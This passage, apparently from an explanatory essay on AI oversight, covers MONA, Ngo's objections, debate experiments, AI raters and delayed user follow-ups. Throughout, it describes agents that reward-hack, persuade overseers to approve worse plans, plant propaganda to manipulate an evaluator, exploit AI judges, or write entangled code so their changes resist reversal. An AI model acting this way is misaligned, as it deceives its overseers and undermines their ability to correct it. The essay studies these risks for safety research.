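Persuasion is harder to notice. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent could explain its action before the overseer judges it, but warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely. If a good argument makes the overseer prefer the worse of two plans, MONA will train the agent to propose that plan. Training in the study by Wen and colleagues similarly favoured convincing arguments for wrong answers.

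Steps can also be too large to judge. If the agent in the programming task had submitted its tests and program together, one step would have contained the whole hack. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use the largest step that overseers can evaluate accurately, while keeping it safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm. They admit that this may severely limit very capable systems, and that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be.

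Dividing a task into smaller steps makes each step easier to inspect, but the overseer must rely more on predicting what comes later to judge the step's value. For example, an overseer can easily see that an agent renamed a file, but whether that was useful depends on everything the agent does next.

An overseer can also underrate a good action. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer judging the move when AlphaGo played it would have disapproved, so MONA would have discouraged such moves. Ordinary reinforcement learning could discover the move because it rewarded winning, which was exactly what the designers wanted. When the reward is flawed, a move that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and people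 may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues accept losing some brilliant moves so that the AI doesn't learn to exploit the flaw.

### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued against myopic training in 2020, mainly because it makes the overseer's job much harder. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people only have to recognise a good result, and the agent works out which actions led to it. With myopic training, the overseer has to know beforehand which actions will work, and may need to understand the task better than the agent does. For example, the overseer has to judge a speech from the draft instead of waiting to see how the audience reacts. Ngo thought training AlphaGo this way would have delayed it by years or decades.

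He also considered letting the overseer watch the whole task before rating each action separately. This makes the ratings better informed, but the overseer will also reward early actions that make the ending look good.

Another argument is mathematical. Let M be the overseer's approval of an action, and define a new reward:

reward = M(this action) − g × M(best next action)

An agent that maximises the total of this reward over the whole task will choose the same actions as one that maximises M a single step at a time. So Ngo is right that short-sighted training doesn't by itself rule out any behaviour, and that if finding well-rated actions requires planning years ahead, the agent may learn to do it. But a developer needs M to calculate the new reward, and in practice would be more likely to reward some measured result, which can go wrong in other ways.

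Ngo's argument about manipulation is the most troubling for MONA. An agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time, planning to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If he predicts it in enough detail, he encounters the propaganda, which may win him over and lead him to approve of the opening. If he can't, he also can't judge other plans that depend on details, such as which bolts a rocket will need in several months. Ngo concluded that if an overseer can train a highly capable agent, the agent can probably manipulate him.

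Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, replied that small mistakes in approval are less likely than small mistakes in a reward for results to make a catastrophic strategy score highly, because the overseer would have to approve of the steps that lead to the catastrophe. Shah also expected overseers to have enough help from AI to be more capable than the agents they train. Ngo confirmed that they mainly disagreed about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences.

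The later experiments give each of them some support. In the loan task, the hack returned when approval came from a detailed simulation of the next decision, which fits Ngo's argument. In the programming task, a crude grade, given without any forecast of the finished program, was enough to train a competent agent. But that task had only two steps, and the model already knew how to program. An agent learning unfamiliar work that takes months would depend much more on its overseer's forecasts.

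## Helping evaluators predict and correcting for their beliefs

MONA works only as well as its overseer can predict the consequences of the AI's actions. Developers could try to improve these predictions by giving the overseer an AI assistant, or they could replace the overseer with an AI. They could also work out how much the overseer's mistaken beliefs affected a rating and correct it, or ask for a second rating after the user has experienced the result.

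### One adviser or two

Saunders and colleagues (2022) studied AI help for evaluators by having models write critiques of summaries. Lang and Forré (2025) recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that these critiques can help people find flaws they would have missed. But according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), larger models produced work that was harder to criticise, even as they became better critics.

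A single critic can also be wrong. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that an honest debater can expose a false claim more easily than its opponent can defend it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each, and then chose again. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

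Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the participants started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so some of the gain may be a return towards that level. The percentages also imply only 92 judges, and with so few, 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing. However, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which debate also helped, improving people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 per cent, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 per cent.

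Combining judges helped further. When Carro and colleagues let groups vote, giving confident members more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent after the debate. Group discussion after the debate brought no further improvement. If nine shoppers believe the same false claim, averaging their ratings doesn't help, but a debate may lead some of them to doubt it.

After a debate, judges were right 61 per cent of the time overall and 75 per cent of the time when they were at least 85 per cent confident. A developer could train only on the confident verdicts, but would have to discard nearly three quarters of all verdicts. Confidence may also be a poor guide to accuracy in other tasks, as it was for the programmers who missed hidden faults in an agent's code.

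In these experiments the single adviser was often instructed to argue for a falsehood. But evaluators usually face an AI that is right most of the time, so they are tempted to agree with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Confirmation bias* by giving 192 people four difficult questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an older OpenAI model, which they knew was usually right.

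Participants got 55 per cent of the answers right on their own and 71 per cent with the model's help. The model alone got 75 per cent, so they would have done better to copy its answers. But copying is useless for training, because ratings that only repeat the model's answers can't correct its mistakes.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading them did not significantly improve overall accuracy, and the probabilities these participants gave were somewhat less accurate than the other group's. But they were right more often when the model was wrong, which is when a rating can teach it something. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis, so the result needs replicating. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

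### From present faults to later effects

Somebody already knew the answers to all these questions. A critic that could read the product listing would have corrected the shopper's forecast. Helping evaluators find faults improves their predictions whenever the later harm depends on a fault that someone could find now.

This covers more cases than it may seem to. A critic could have pointed out the missing comparisons and high computing costs that reviewers of the AI-written research ideas at first overlooked, and raised the question of who would recruit the native speakers that one proposal called for. But it could not have shown whether the proposed method would work.

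Debate also loses some of its advantage when the disagreement is about the future. A debater can refute a false statement about a document by quoting the document. But if one AI says that a user will be happier after leaving his job and another says he won't, neither can show the judge what will happen, so the judge may favour whichever AI tells the better story.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) provides some direct evidence that AI can help people predict. In its experiment, 991 people answered six forecasting questions with an AI assistant available. One assistant was meant to give advice as good as that of the best human forecasters. Another was designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often such events normally happen). Both made people's predictions 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than those of a control group, whose weaker model gave no numerical forecasts.

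Excluding one unusual question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41 per cent and the flawed one by 29 per cent. The gain from flawed advice is encouraging, but it also suggests that an evaluator could find a helper useful without noticing its bias. The participants were also forecasting events in the world. Forecasting the results of an AI's own advice is harder, because training can reward the AI for making that forecast go wrong.

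### AI raters and shared blind spots

An AI rater doesn't tire, and it can read a long document that a hurried person would skim. It may also know more. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the larger AI judges already got most of the questions right before any debate:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
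| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

The changes for Gemini and Claude could be due to chance, but Gemma, a small open model, clearly became worse. After questioning a single adviser, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell significantly, from 84 to 77 per cent. So a stronger model can lead a rater to a wrong answer on a question the rater would otherwise have answered correctly.

AI raters can inherit human mistakes through their training. If a developer trains a rater on experts' early scores for research proposals, it will learn to overrate the same proposals the experts did. A rater that imitates a particular person may be harder to correct than that person. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, reading a debate lowered its accuracy on related questions from 13 to 8 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same instruction, improved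 from 4 to 20 per cent. Because both models were instructed to be wrong, these results may be weak evidence about ordinary raters. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges that imitated people of various backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for people.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that seven AI judges were no more accurate than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. In panels of identical models, lone dissenters gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern, and discussion among seven judges from different models raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent.

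Variety matters even more once training begins. Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and the model it trains can converge on the same blind spots. Suppose a coding agent makes twenty kinds of mistake, and its AI critic can recognise ten of them. Training on ratings informed by the critic removes those ten. The critic's ability hasn't changed, but it now catches none of the mistakes that remain. An evaluator who has learned to trust the agent's work when the critic reports no problems will approve them all. A developer who tested the critic only before training would still expect it to catch half.

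Debate training is meant to avoid this by rewarding one model for finding faults in another's work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player proposes a solution, a second criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues call their results the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. They also cite Wells and colleagues (2026), where training with a weaker AI judge improved answers to mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Debate also can't alert the judge to a harm that neither debater can foresee.

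### Inferring values from mistaken ratings

A developer can also leave the evaluator's mistake alone and correct for it afterwards. Lang and Forré assume that a rating depends on both what the evaluator wants and what he thinks the AI did. If the developer knows what the evaluator thought the AI did, the developer can use the rating to infer what the evaluator wants.

They describe an output by its features, such as whether a program works and whether it is secure. The evaluator has a value for each feature, and the developer doesn't know these values. In simplified form:

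rating = Σ (amount of the feature he believes is present) × (its value to him)

true utility = Σ (amount actually present) × (its value to him)

The values are the same in both lines, so the developer can work them out from the ratings and beliefs, then apply them to what the AI really did.

Suppose an evaluator rates three programs that all do their job. The second has a security hole that anyone would notice, and the third has one that he misses.

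| Program | What is there | What the evaluator believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | works, secure | works, secure | 4 |
| B | works, obvious hole | works, has a hole | −2 |
| C | works, hidden hole | works, secure | 4 |

A developer who ignores the evaluator's beliefs sees that the two programs with holes have an average rating of 1, which is 3 points below the secure program, and concludes that a hole lowers a program's value by 3 points. A developer who knows that the evaluator missed the hole in C treats C's rating as a rating of a secure program. Only B's rating then reflects the evaluator's view of holes, so this developer concludes that a hole lowers a program's value by 6 points and corrects C's rating from 4 to 4 − 6 = −2.

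The difference matters if the agent could also decline the task and declining is worth 0. With the first estimate, C scores 1, so training favours it over declining, but with the second, training favours declining.

The correction depends on program B. If the evaluator never noticed a security hole, his ratings would be the same whether he liked or disliked them. Lang and Forré give a similar example, in which a reward for vulnerable code fits the ratings as well as the true reward does. Adding one program whose vulnerability the evaluator recognises removes the ambiguity. He can miss some faults, but he has to recognise some cases of each kind that matters.

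### When the developer misjudges the beliefs

Now suppose the evaluator did see the hole in C and correctly decided it was harmless because the program would never be connected to the internet. His rating of 4 is right, and a developer who assumes he missed the hole would wrongly cut the rating to −2.

The opposite mistake is to assume that the evaluator saw a hole when he actually missed it. The developer then estimates the hole's harm at 3 points again and scores C at 1, although it is worth −2. The evaluator's rating is 4 in either case, so the developer can't tell from the ratings alone which assumption is correct. Asking the evaluator to list the problems he noticed would help, but would make ratings slower and more expensive.

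Lang and Forré acknowledge that it is unrealistic to know exactly what evaluators believe. They prove that a developer can instead use a broader model of beliefs, if it can express whatever the true model could and the ratings still determine a single answer. The broader model may leave more answers consistent with the ratings, so it may need more varied examples.

They also suggest how someone might build one. A capable language model represents many concepts in its internal activations, and these could serve as the features. The developer would also need a version of the model with the evaluator's limited understanding, which might come from prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator or from using an earlier, less capable checkpoint. The developer would then learn which features the evaluator values by predicting their ratings from the limited version's features, and apply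 those values to the full model's understanding of the output.

Nobody knows yet whether this works, and Lang and Forré call simulating the evaluator's beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal. A prompt can make a model answer like a less informed person without changing what the model represents internally. If the limited version still represents the hidden hole, the developer will treat the evaluator as having seen it, which is the second mistake above.

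To cover later effects, the features would have to include what happens after the advice, such as whether the user regrets it. The full model would have to predict this, so the AI would do the forecasting instead of the evaluator. That could be a sensible division of labour, with people supplying the values and a better forecaster supplying the facts. But it doesn't protect the developer where the AI's forecasts are also wrong.

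### Asking again after days or weeks

A developer can collect a later rating instead of correcting an early one. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should offer users at least one optional mode aimed at long-term well-being. They propose asking follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate models, and later to train them if the questions prove valid.

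They give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may well be true. But when repeated over several weeks, it can help the person put off looking honestly at the situation. No single reply was bad, so an evaluator who rated each one separately would miss the problem.

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, from least to most resource-intensive. The first scores each reply for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. The second comes from a model trained to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their results and ranks those that end in less regret higher. Only the third relies directly on results. The other two still contain forecasts, though researchers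 can test these against later reports.

The hardest problem is tracing a result to its cause. Someone who feels worse after a month may have had forty conversations with a chatbot and also a bad month at work. Randomly assigning people to different models solves this on average, but detecting small effects takes many people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, a developer needs about 6,300 replies for each model. If one person in five answers, it must contact more than 31,000 people per model. A company with millions of users could do this to choose between two models, but could hardly do it for every pair of answers in a training set. Follow-ups therefore seem better suited to checking whether a reward that is easier to collect works than to replacing it.

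Delay is also a problem, because a company that waits three months for answers may have replaced the model by the time they arrive. Anderson and colleagues recommend repeating the same evaluations after each major update, which would at least show whether a new version behaves differently.

Missing replies can also distort the comparison. Suppose 100 people take advice from each of two chatbots. The first harms 40 of them and the second harms 20. A month later, half of the satisfied users answer a survey, and so do half of those harmed by the second chatbot. But most of those harmed by the first have stopped using it, and only two reply. The first chatbot gets 30 good reports and 2 bad ones, so 94 per cent are good. The second gets 40 good and 10 bad, or 80 per cent. Training on these reports would favour the more harmful chatbot. The ranking would have been correct if harmed and satisfied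 users of both chatbots had replied at the same rate.

Privacy makes this harder, because to connect a result with the advice that led to it, a company has to keep a record of a conversation about, say, a divorce, and contact the same person weeks later. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups should be voluntary and collect as little as possible. But people who volunteer for a mode that challenges them may react well to challenges that would upset others, so the results may not apply to everyone.

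Some later signals can be collected without a survey. A shop knows which televisions customers return, and a software team can see which of an agent's changes somebody later reversed. These records take little effort to collect and usually concern a particular purchase or change, which makes the cause easier to trace. But they leave out many bad outcomes. The man who paid $180 too much for his dishwasher had no reason to return it, and someone whom a chatbot talked out of a good purchase has nothing to return. Reversals can also mislead, because a team may reverse a sound change when its plans change, or leave a bad one in place because nobody has found the fault.

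If training uses such records, an agent could also learn to write code so entangled with the rest of the program that removing it would be too much trouble.

OpenAI's promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight doesn't show how well such a signal works. To find out, a company could train one model on immediate ratings and another on later ones, randomly assign users to the two models, and try as hard to reach users who left as those who stayed.
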